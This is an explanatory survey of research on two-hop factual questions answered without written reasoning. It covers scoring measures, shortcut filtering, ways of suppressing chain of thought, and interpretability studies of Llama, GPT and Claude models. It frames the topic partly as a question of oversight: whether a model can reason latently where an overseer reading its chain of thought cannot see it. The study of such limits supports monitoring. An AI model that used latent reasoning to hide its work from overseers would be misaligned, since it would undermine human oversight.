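# Two-hop factual questions answered without written reasoning: language models from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, 2020 to 2026

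## What a two-hop question asks and how answers without written reasoning are scored

Answering a two-hop question requires recalling one fact and using it to recall a second. An example is "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and the element with atomic number 86 is radon. These are the question's two single-hop facts. The number 86, which links them but does not appear in the question, is called the bridge entity. A three-hop question adds another step, for example by asking which column of the periodic table that element is in.

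Researchers have tested large language models on questions of this kind, from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to its GPT-6 Astra (2026). A language model learns to generate text by training on a great deal of it, and usually learns both Tesla's age and the periodic table in the process. But it may not be able to combine the two facts without writing anything down in between.

Two-hop questions matter in practice to people who want to supervise AI systems. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that when a model "thinks out loud", an overseer can read its reasoning before it acts. That helps only if the model needs to write its reasoning out, and a two-hop question is about the simplest case in which it might. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) add in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that two-hop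 questions also matter for correcting errors. If a model builds its two-hop answers out of single-hop facts, an engineer who edits one fact also fixes every answer that depends on it, but the edit will not carry over if the model has learned the combined answers separately.

### Why answering at once is different

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, which runs the whole input through a stack of layers from bottom to top.

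A model that is allowed a chain of thought (CoT, reasoning written before the answer) can first write "Tesla died at 86". The bridge entity, "86", is then part of the input when the next forward pass starts at the bottom layer, so the model only has to answer a single-hop question about element 86.

A model that must answer immediately gets no such restart, so it has to find the bridge entity and then use it in a single pass through its layers. This is called latent reasoning because it happens in the model's internal computation and not in text. Balesni and colleagues explain the difficulty with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Earlier research suggests that a model stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If it stores "John Lennon performed Imagine" around layer 10 and "Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" around layer 20, it can look them up in order.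 If the positions are swapped, the model finds "John Lennon" only after passing the layers that could have supplied "Yoko Ono". If facts were spread evenly across the layers, half of all pairs would be in the right order, so this obstacle alone would leave accuracy at about 50%. Balesni and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, since a model may store some facts in more than one place.

Some wrong answers look as if the model completed only the first hop. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains and found that their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which reviews several studies of model internals, similarly reports that a model often retrieves the right bridge entity but then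 doesn't use it in its higher layers.

Telling a model to think harder does not replace written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score higher when Yang and colleagues told it to think step by step "but do it only internally" and hinted at which intermediate fact to look up. They conjecture that chain of thought works mainly because writing the bridge entity gives the model a clear and early representation of it.

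### Three scores

The simplest score is no-CoT accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when the model must give the answer immediately, with no written reasoning. If a test has $N$ questions and the model gets $R$ of them right, then

$$\text{no-CoT accuracy} = \frac{R}{N}.$$

The other two scores need more work from the tester, who has to ask each single-hop question separately as well. Let $K$ be the number of two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, and let $J$ be the number of those $K$ that it also answers correctly in their joined form. The compositionality gap, a measure that Ofir Press and colleagues introduced with tests of GPT-3, is the share of known pairs that the model fails to join:

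$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{K - J}{K}.$$

Latent composability looks at the same questions from the side of success. It is the share of known pairs that the model joins correctly without stating the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues also discard right answers that the model may have guessed. If $E$ is the number of right answers discarded for either reason, then

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{J - E}{K - E}.$$

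With nothing to discard, latent composability is one minus the compositionality gap.

An invented example shows why the choice of score matters. Models A and B answer the same 1,000 two-hop questions. Model B is newer and has learned far more facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither model gets a question right unless it has learned both facts, and there are no guesses to discard.

| | Model A | Model B |
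|---|---|---|
| Questions ($N$) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both single-hop facts known ($K$) | 400 | 900 |
| Two-hop questions answered correctly ($R = J$) | 160 | 360 |
| No-CoT accuracy | 16% | 36% |
| Compositionality gap | 60% | 60% |
| Latent composability | 40% | 40% |

Under these assumptions, accuracy is the share of pairs known times the share of known pairs joined, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for model A and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for model B. Accuracy more than doubles, entirely because model B knows more pairs. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that aggregate benchmark scores mix gains in knowledge with gains in reasoning.

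That paper describes the compositionality gap more loosely, as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. This definition can change how models compare. If single-hop accuracy is the share of pairs with both single-hop answers right, model A drops from 40% to 16%, a fall of 24 points, and model B drops from 90% to 36%, a fall of 54. Model B, the newer model, then looks much worse at joining facts, although both models join 40% of the pairs they answer correctly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses the conditional form, measuring how often the two-hop answer is right when both single-hop answers are right.

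Even the conditional form can mislead, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. Model B's 900 known pairs might include all 400 of model A's, plus 500 obscure ones. Say model B answers 200 of the shared 400 correctly and 160 of the obscure 500. Its total is still 360 and its composability still 40%. But on the shared questions it scores 50% against model A's 40%, an improvement in joining facts that the overall figure doesn't reflect. For this reason Yang and colleagues also compute "comparative latent composability", which uses only questions whose single-hop facts every compared model knows and excludes any that one of the models may have guessed.

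In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions built from them, a compositionality gap of 40%. When the same 20 questions were phrased differently, it got 14 right, and the gap fell to 30%.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts, by taking a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of shortcut.

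One shortcut is a memorised link between the first and last entities. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" can produce the answer without identifying the year. Sometimes part of a name is enough. If a question asks for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, a model can link the word "Washington" directly to "The Star-Spangled Banner".

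One of the chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* runs from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. The tower is in Paris, and many texts mention the two together, so a model may answer "Paris" without first identifying France. Qwen3's score of 12 out of 20 therefore probably overstates how often it made both hops. To limit this problem, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose first and last entities never appear together in a large sample of training text.

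The other kind of shortcut is a guess at a common answer. Yang and colleagues asked a model who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born. She was born in 1921, and the model correctly answered Albert Einstein. They then removed the reference to Balke's birth, so that the prompt mentioned the physics prize "in the year" without saying which year. The model still answered Einstein, whose name is likely to follow a mention of that prize.

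Their filter generalises this check, which they took from earlier work by Eden Biran and colleagues. Each question has two blanked versions. One replaces the named individual with "the person", and the other omits the whole description of the bridge entity. If the model answers the full question correctly and also gets either blanked version right, the question is excluded from the count. If 40 of model A's 160 right answers fail this test, its latent composability drops from 160/400, or 40%, to 120/360, or 33%. The filter is strict because it may also exclude questions where the model did work out Balke's birth year but would have guessed Einstein anyway. No one can distinguish these cases from pure guesses by looking only at the model's answers.

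### Keeping the model from reasoning in text

A no-CoT score also depends on the model having written no reasoning, and most current models write some unless a tester prevents it, usually with an instruction. Balesni and colleagues used matched prompts. In the chain-of-thought condition they told the model to answer "step by step", and in the other they told it to answer directly, with no text before or after the answer. Yang and colleagues tried several formats by hand and found that a fill-in-the-blank task suppressed reasoning best. They gave the model a sentence ending in a blank and told it to "write down only what goes in the blank".

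Worked examples help to fix the answer format. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a December 2025 experiment on mathematics problems, placed ten solved problems before each test problem, laid out as earlier turns of the conversation with only the answer in each reply. It also used prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply, here "Answer:", so that the natural next token is the answer. For models that do not accept a prefilled reply, it put the same word at the end of the question. The study also placed filler tokens after the problem to give the model more positions at which to compute. Filler tokens are text without useful content, such as counting to 300. The tester fixes this text in advance, so the model cannot write a bridge entity into it.

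Testers can also cap the length of the reply. A limit of twenty tokens, for example, leaves room for little more than a name, but a short chain of thought such as "1984, United States" still fits, so a person or a program has to check the replies. Yang and colleagues searched every correct reply for the bridge entity and discarded the question if the entity appeared before the answer. This check was necessary because some models ignored the instruction. One model, asked to complete a sentence about the national anthem of a college's country, began by stating that the country was India. Yang and colleagues also discarded replies that listed the right answer among several candidates, as in a multiple-choice test.

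These methods work only on text that the tester can see. Since about 2024, AI companies have released models trained to reason at length before they reply, often in tokens that the user never sees in full. A model may produce hundreds of hidden tokens about Tesla before replying with only the word "radon". Testers therefore rely on the provider's application programming interface (API), through which programs send requests to a model. The API has a setting for how much the model should reason, and it returns a count of reasoning tokens with the reply.

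The settings differ between companies, and some have no off position:

- On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps thinking permanently on. A request to disable it returns an error, and so does a request with a prefilled reply. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the same limits for Fable 5.1, and the ban on prefilling was already in place on Fable 5.
- Developers cannot turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a page of its Japanese documentation. On Gemini 3 Flash a "minimal" setting makes thinking unlikely without ruling it out. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the thinking levels as relative allowances, with no strict guarantee about the number of tokens.
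- For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results at a reasoning effort of "none", so an off setting seems to exist.

When the setting is missing or in doubt, testers rely on instructions and the count of reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) ran Astra at "low" effort with a prompt that described an "immediate-recall mode" and required the final answer as the first token. The API reported no hidden reasoning tokens. In September 2026, Subramani tested the same model on hand-written questions, told it not to reason, and asked for one-word answers. The reasoning token count was zero on all 540 samples.

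The count comes from the provider, and outsiders can't audit it directly. Subramani offers some indirect support for it. Astra got some of the hardest questions wrong at least some of the time, which would be odd if it were working them out in full through hidden reasoning. Subramani also suspects that it may be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning. If so, any fair no-CoT comparison will have to leave out some of the strongest current models.

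### Five conditions for comparing generations

Suppose an older model scores 16% and a newer one 36%. Before anyone reads that as progress in joining facts, five conditions should hold.

1. Both models answered the same questions. Some facts are much easier to join than others, so a new question set can move the score by itself. The rise from 12 to 14 correct answers in the Qwen3 example came from a change of phrasing alone, though on 20 questions two answers is not much evidence of anything.

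2. The prompting was comparable. This covers the instruction, the number of worked examples, any filler tokens and the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra's immediate-recall prompt is a case in point. The comparison scores for the earlier GPT-5.5 came from another prompt, with effort set to "none" and eight samples per question where Astra had one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* judges that the change of prompt does no harm. That may well be right, given how large most of the differences are, but running GPT-5.5 again with the new prompt would settle it.

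3. Reasoning was really off, for both models. A failure here usually favours the newer model, since older ones had no hidden reasoning to leak. An instruction not to reason is weak evidence by itself. An instruction together with a reported count of zero reasoning tokens, and a search of the replies for the bridge entity, is a good deal stronger.

4. The tester checked the single-hop facts for every model. Without this check, models A and B look like a story about reasoning when they are a story about knowledge. The cleanest comparison uses only pairs that all the models know, and that has a cost: the shared set shrinks to what the weakest model knows. Those will tend to be famous facts about famous people, where memorised links are also most likely.

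5. The scores are clear of both chance and the ceiling. If guessing yields 5% on a set of 300 questions, random variation moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points either way (one standard error), and a rise from 4% to 6% means next to nothing. At the other end, a model that answers everything correctly could have handled harder questions, and the score does not show how much harder. GPT-6 Astra reached at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in its no-CoT test, against four for GPT-5.5. On a task of chained look-ups it scored 100%, with up to ten steps in the chain, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The improvement on that task is at least 37 points, and the test cannot show how much further Astra's ability extends.

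## Model sizes compared within one family, from GPT-3 to Llama 2

Models are easiest to compare fairly when one team tests several sizes from the same family. These models share a design and most of their training data, and they answer the same questions under the same prompt. They differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Two of the best-known early studies of two-hop questions made this kind of comparison, one with GPT-3 and one with Meta's Llama 2.

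### Two-hop accuracy in the GPT-3 family

Ofir Press and colleagues published *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* in 2022. Their question set, Compositional Celebrities, was designed to join pairs of common facts that rarely appear together in writing. Each question starts from a famous person's birthplace or birth year and asks for something about that country or year. One question asks for the calling code of the painter Frida Kahlo's birthplace. Many texts mention that Kahlo was born in Mexico, and many list Mexico's calling code, +52, but very few mention both Kahlo and the code. The set has about 8,600 questions in 17 categories, most of which use a birthplace.

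The team tested GPT-3 at several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, along with versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt opened with two solved examples from the same category, and the model had to answer directly. The team asked each model the single-hop questions separately.

Larger models answered more questions of both kinds correctly, but single-hop accuracy rose faster than two-hop accuracy. The compositionality gap stayed at roughly 40% regardless of model size or training method. As with the invented models A and B, a constant gap is enough to widen the difference between the two accuracies as a model learns more facts.

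Accuracy varied widely between categories of question. The instruction-trained model text-davinci-002 answered 45.4% of all the two-hop questions correctly, but its score was 84.6% on questions about the internet domain of a person's birthplace and 1.2% on questions about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year. It answered 80% of the single-hop questions correctly, so missing facts explain only part of its failures. It would have scored about 43% on a test split equally between domain and Nobel questions, roughly half its score on domain questions alone. The overall score therefore depends about as much on the mix of categories as on the model.

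Press and colleagues also found that GPT-3 joined two facts more often when it was more confident of each one. The compositionality gap doesn't measure this confidence, because a pair counts as known whenever the model gets both facts right, even if only barely. A larger model could be more confident of the facts a smaller model knows and still show the same gap, if it also knows many new facts with little confidence.

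*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that the gap did shrink with size in newer model families. In Llama 3 it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, and in OLMo 2, an open model family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the instruction-trained version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion one.

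Their test is quite different from the 2022 one, though. It pooled 100 examples from each of four tasks, only two of which require recalling facts about the world: the capital of the country where a park is located, and the birth year of a book's author. The other two were finding the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt gave ten pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a park and a capital city, instead of a question, and the model had to infer the task from them. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction naming the task, the gap fell more steeply with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Some of the gap in the main test may therefore come from models misidentifying the task.

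Press and colleagues' result holds for GPT-3 on their questions, but it is not a general law about scale, although researchers still often cite it as one. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) opens its review of earlier work by stating that increasing scale alone does not solve the compositionality gap. That is right if "solve" means eliminate, but the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 figures are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that scale makes no difference.

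### Which hop improves with size in Llama 2

A flat gap also doesn't show whether a model fails to find the bridge entity or finds it and then doesn't use it. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tried to measure the two hops separately. They looked inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B).

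Their question set, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and comes with a single-hop version, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prompts fall into 52 types, such as the birth city of a novel's author or the stock exchange that lists a video game's developer. No type makes up more than 7.4% of the set. For facts that change, such as who runs a company, the team used the answer that was correct on January 1, 2022, to suit Llama 2's training data.

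The measure of the first hop works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on to the next. It takes three steps:

1. Run the two-hop prompt and record the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", at some layer.
2. Convert that hidden state into probabilities for the next token, as if the layer were the model's last, and read off the probability of "Stevie", the first token of the bridge entity's name. The logarithm of this probability is the entity recall score.
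3. Replace the phrase with one that does not describe Stevie Wonder, and compare the scores. One replacement changes the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'". The other changes the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

In symbols, if $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score for every token, then

$$\text{entity recall}^{\ell} = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^{\ell})\, W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}.$$

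LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first hop counts as a success when the original prompt scores higher than the altered one. A model that cannot identify the singer of "Superstition" would succeed half the time by chance.

For the second hop, the team asked whether the model puts the bridge entity to use. If it does, then a stronger internal signal for Stevie Wonder should make the model complete the two-hop prompt more as it would complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The team measured the similarity of the two completions with a consistency score. If $\mathbf{p}_2$ and $\mathbf{p}_1$ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop and single-hop prompts, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, then

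$$\text{consistency} = -\tfrac{1}{2} H(\mathbf{p}_2, \mathbf{p}_1) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(\mathbf{p}_1, \mathbf{p}_2).$$

They then nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises entity recall fastest,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell}(\alpha) = \mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \alpha \, \nabla_{\mathbf{x}^{\ell}} \text{entity recall}^{\ell},$$

and checked whether consistency begins to rise as $\alpha$ increases from zero. If it does, the second hop counts as a success. Luck again gives 50%, which the team confirmed on an untrained model.

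The table gives the success rate at each model's best layer and the number of prompt types, out of 52, on which the success rate passed 80%.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Types above 80%, first hop, song changed | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| Types above 80%, first hop, relation changed | 21 | 27 | 38 |
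| Types above 80%, second hop | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The first hop improved with size, mostly between 13B and 70B, but the second hop did not, and the number of prompt types with a strong second hop fell by half. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the gap stayed flat in GPT-3, since a model that gets better at identifying Stevie Wonder but no better at using that information will still fail to name his mother.

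The team also counted how often both hops succeeded on the same prompt, where chance would give 25%. When the song (or its equivalent) changed, the 7B model reached 46%, and the larger models did no better. When the relation changed, the rate rose from 38% at 7B to 43% at 70B. The 7B model's 46% is about what two independent hops would produce, since its separate success rates of 71% and 64% multiply to about 45%. Some prompt types did better than these averages. With the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed the team's threshold of 64% for both hops together when the song changed.

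These percentages measure how often two internal quantities moved in the right direction, not how far they moved or whether the model answered correctly. A prompt can therefore count as a success on both hops even when the model's answer is wrong. A 70B model that uses the bridge entity twice as strongly as a 7B model would score the same on the second hop if it does so on the same share of prompts. It could even score lower, because once a model has clearly identified Stevie Wonder, strengthening that signal may do little for the answer, and the direction of any small remaining effect could be close to random. The first-hop result therefore seems firmer. The second-hop result is a reason to suspect that scale doesn't help much on that hop, but it doesn't show that larger models answer no better.

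The prompts are also open to shortcuts, a weakness that Yang and colleagues took up in their November 2024 paper.

### Moving an internal state to an earlier layer

If the second hop is the weak point, the order of the layers may explain why. In the earlier question about "Imagine", for example, the model may identify John Lennon in too late a layer to look up his spouse. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation directly in *Hopping Too Late*.

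The study tested six models on two-hop prompts: Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, and two sizes of Pythia, an open model family made for research. It used 82,020 prompts built from Wikidata, a set that later studies used to score much newer models. For each model, prompts that it could answer with part of the question missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", were removed. This took out 10% to 14% of the prompts. The study then drew two samples for each model, one of prompts it answered correctly and one where it got both single-hop facts right but the two-hop answer wrong. The samples were balanced by type of bridge entity, so accuracy can't be calculated from their sizes.

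To read the hidden states they used Patchscopes, which has the model itself describe what a hidden state contains. The tester writes a prompt that lists a few names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder, "x". The tester then replaces the model's hidden state for "x" with the one under study and lets the model continue. If the model describes John Lennon, the hidden state contained information about him in a form the model could use.

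In the 13B Llama 2, on questions it answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 of 40, at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine". The final answer became readable around layer 17, at the last word of the prompt. This order is consistent with the model completing one hop before the other. The bridge entity was often readable on failed questions too. In the 8B Llama 3, it appeared in 46% of cases whether or not the model answered correctly, but on failed questions it appeared later, around layer 12 on average, compared with layer 9 on correctly answered ones.

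Biran and colleagues then tried to fix the failures with a method they call back-patching. They record a hidden state at a later layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the recorded state at the same word in an earlier layer, from which the model continues. This gives a hidden state that already represents John Lennon a second pass through layers that may hold the fact about his spouse, without adding any new information.

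Back-patching produced the right answer on 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and which word's state was moved. In Llama 3, moving the state at the last word fixed 47% of failures in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model. Many of these models evidently contained the information needed to answer but had too few layers left to use it.

However, the method tries many combinations of a later and an earlier layer and counts a question as fixed if any one of them works. The 32-layer 8B Llama 3 has up to 496 combinations and the 80-layer 70B model up to 3,160, so some of the larger model's higher repair rate may come from having more attempts. The tester also has to know the right answer to recognise which combination worked, and the paper does not propose back-patching as a practical way of answering questions. The results are still quite strong evidence about the cause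 of the failures, and better evidence than accuracy scores alone could provide.

### Whether correct answers pass through the bridge entity

Work on Llama 2 and Llama 3 suggested that early layers find the bridge entity, later layers use it, and the model fails when the first step finishes too late. Later studies of model internals have complicated this account.

The clearest single example in its favour comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or state capitals, and mapped how these features influence one another. On that map, the Dallas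 features activate the Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

The map was of a stand-in for Claude and couldn't prove anything about Claude itself, so the team intervened on Claude directly. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that prompt it to name a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. In the most telling test, the team took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, turned them on in the Dallas prompt, and turned the Texas features off. Claude answered "Sacramento", California's capital, which it would not have done if it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

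But the map also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, and both routes contribute to the correct answer. Earlier papers tended to assume that a given answer came from either joining facts or taking a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying picture on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a commercial model can make both hops internally, but not how often one does.

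Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at many more questions and found that the model's route to the answer varies by task. They searched the hidden states of the 3B Llama 3 for the intermediate answer in cases where the model got both the single-hop questions and the joined question right. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite nearly always appeared before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared before the year. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). The model seems about as able to reach the right answer without the intermediate answer as with it.

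The model may represent the director in a way that Khandelwal and Pavlick can't detect, because their main method looks only for the first token of the name, in the form the model uses for its output. They repeated the search with a version of Patchscopes and by transplanting hidden states between tasks, and both gave broadly similar results. The transplants had their clearest effect on the translation tasks, where the intermediate answer had been easiest to detect. These results support the view that there are two routes, but they don't rule out that the model sometimes represented the director undetected.

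It is also unclear whether models always resolve the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to the 8B Llama 3 and GPT-J, a 6B open model from 2021, using MQuAKE, a set of questions with two, three or four hops. If each hop occupied later layers than the one before, the bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. On two-hop questions, it did on average. In Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared around layer 5 and the answer around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the average order reversed, with the final answer readable slightly before the first bridge entity.

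Individual questions varied considerably around the averages, even those with only two hops. Among the 258 two-hop questions for which both entities were readable in Llama 3, the answer became readable first in 37%. The share was 46% on three-hop questions and 70% on four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues propose that models do not work through the hops in strict order because the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from later hops. In their account, deeper layers then pick out the fact that answers the question.

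There are two reasons to be careful with the 37%. First, Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where the model may name a common country or city at random and sometimes happen to be right. The paper filters its results for this and finds the same pattern in the averages. Second, the inverted cases may include many shortcuts. The paper requires correct answers to the single-hop questions, but this does not exclude a memorised link between the first and last entities, which would make the answer readable early. The paper also connects early recall of the answer with shortcuts.

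On two-hop questions, models still seem to usually identify the bridge entity first and then the answer, but a large minority of correct answers may not follow this order. None of these studies compares successive generations of models, so they can't show whether newer models go through the bridge entity more often than older ones.

### What a comparison of sizes can and cannot show

Comparing sizes within a family isolates the effect of scale better than any other design. The improvement in Llama 2's first hop from 7B to 70B, for example, can't be due to a new prompt or a different question set. But when developers build a new generation of models, they also change the training data, train for longer and alter the later stages of training. Most of these factors stay constant within a family, so comparing sizes can't show their effects.

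Liu and colleagues' counts hint that factors other than model size matter. Among two-hop questions whose single-hop parts it answered correctly, GPT-J failed on 298 of 531, a compositionality gap of 56%. The 8B Llama 3, released three years later and only slightly larger, failed on 420 of 1,029, a gap of 41%. On three-hop questions, the gap was 73% for GPT-J and 59% for Llama 3. The comparison is imperfect because each model was scored on a different set of questions and correct guesses were not removed. Still, the two-hop difference is larger than the change Press and colleagues found across the whole range of GPT-3 sizes, and model size can explain very little of it.

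The gaps reported in different papers do not show whether models improved between 2022 and 2025, because the tests differed. The gap was roughly 40% for GPT-3 in 2022 and 39% for the 405B Llama 3 in 2025. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested without a reasoning stage. GPT-3 answered written questions about celebrities, while the newer models saw bare pairs of inputs and outputs, half of them about Spanish words and arithmetic. Results within a single question set ranged from 1.2% to 84.6% by category, so the agreement to within a point between GPT-3 and Llama 3 is a coincidence.

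Putting the 2022 questions to newer models would address this, but no published study seems to have done so and scored the answers. The closest is *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Shalev, Feder and Goldstein gave 6,547 prompts from Compositional Celebrities, covering its 14 types of birthplace question, to Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, the 8B Llama 3, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. They were studying hidden states, and they reworded the prompts so that the next token would begin the answer. They found that the middle layers activate many candidate countries at once, and that the strength of these signals predicts fairly well which final answers the model will favour. This resembles the broad recall that Liu and colleagues later proposed, but the paper gives no accuracy figure to compare with GPT-3's.

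Rerunning the test would not be difficult, since the questions are public and short and a tester could reuse the original two-example prompts. The main worry is that newer models may have been trained on some of the questions, which have been online since 2022. A tester could address this by writing new questions in the same 17 categories about people who became famous later, then comparing scores on the old and new questions. Reporting each category separately would matter even more, because gains on Nobel laureates would be much stronger evidence that a newer model can join facts than another few points on internet domains would be.

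## Surveys of many models on questions screened for shortcuts

Shortcuts are a bigger worry when comparing models from several companies than when comparing sizes within one developer's family. Companies rarely disclose their training text, so testers can't easily tell whether the answer to a two-hop question appeared in one model's training text but not in another's. Two surveys published in November 2024 tried to screen out such questions before scoring the models.

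### The screening behind SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues used the stricter screening for SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a question set they published in November 2024 and revised in 2025. They estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier two-hop set were open to shortcuts, which gave them reason to be strict.

Each SOCRATES question joins two facts from Wikidata, such as the year a person was born and the winner of a prize in that year. The screening works as follows:

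1. Choose the relations and facts so that the person or thing named in the question has no obvious connection with the answer.
2. Search about 4.8 billion documents, which stand in for the companies' undisclosed training text, and remove every question whose first and last entities appear together in any of them.
3. Check by web search for pages that mention both entities.
4. Ask each model the question with key details blanked out, and discard right answers that the model could have guessed.

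The document search removes a question if a single document mentions both entities, even if the document doesn't describe how they are related. The question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, for example, would be very unlikely to pass. The guessing test runs separately for each model, so two models can be scored on somewhat different questions.

Of the 7,232 questions in the set, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity, 166 have a country, and 91 have something else. The screening probably explains much of this imbalance. Texts about a person often mention the person's country along with its capital or currency, but very few texts about an actress mention who won the physics prize in the year she was born.

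### Countries and years as bridge entities

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models reached a latent composability above 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but the best score was about 6% when it was a year.

Missing knowledge can't explain the 6%, because latent composability counts only questions whose two single-hop facts the model answered correctly. The difficulty of the questions themselves can't explain it either, because the models did much better when they could write out their reasoning first. Larger models had only slightly higher latent composability than smaller ones.

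Two years earlier, GPT-3 had similarly done far better with birthplaces than with birth years on questions without this screening. The way SOCRATES filters its questions therefore does not fully explain the contrast between countries and years.

It is unclear why years are so much harder. One possible explanation comes from Balesni and colleagues' reply to an online question about why models join familiar facts more easily than newly taught ones. They said they had no good explanation, but suggested that a bridge entity may need to appear in many facts, both as the answer and as the subject. Countries often appear in both roles. For example, many texts give Norway as someone's birthplace, and many others name its capital or its king. A year such as 1921 is very often the answer (she was born in 1921) but less often the subject.

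Some of the gap between 80% and 6% could also come from models guessing a country from a person's name. Turid Balke sounds Norwegian, so a model may be able to guess Norway without recalling where she was born, but names don't reveal birth years in the same way. A model that guesses Norway and then recalls its capital still has to use the bridge entity for the second hop, but it has skipped the recall that the first hop is supposed to test. Replacing the name with "the person" doesn't detect these guesses because it also removes the clue.

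Yang and colleagues found two further signs that the models were combining facts rather than recalling memorised answers. The bridge entity appeared more often in the models' hidden states on question types where latent composability was higher. Latent composability also emerged during training, so researchers can follow its development in a single model. Neither result proves that a particular correct answer went through the bridge entity, but there would be no reason to expect the first result if the models had only memorised the answers.

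The survey provides limited evidence about progress between generations, because all 41 models were available by November 2024 and most of the variation in the results is between types of question. It is most useful as a baseline for models of that period.

### How the mix of questions changes the average

Because 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge, a model's average score mostly reflects how it does on those questions. Suppose a model knows all the facts, combines the two facts correctly in 80% of the questions with a country as the bridge and 6% of those with a year, and never has an answer discarded as a guess. Its overall score would be between 7.6% and 8.9%, depending on how it does on the 91 questions with other kinds of bridge. If the set were split evenly between country and year questions, the same model would score 43%.

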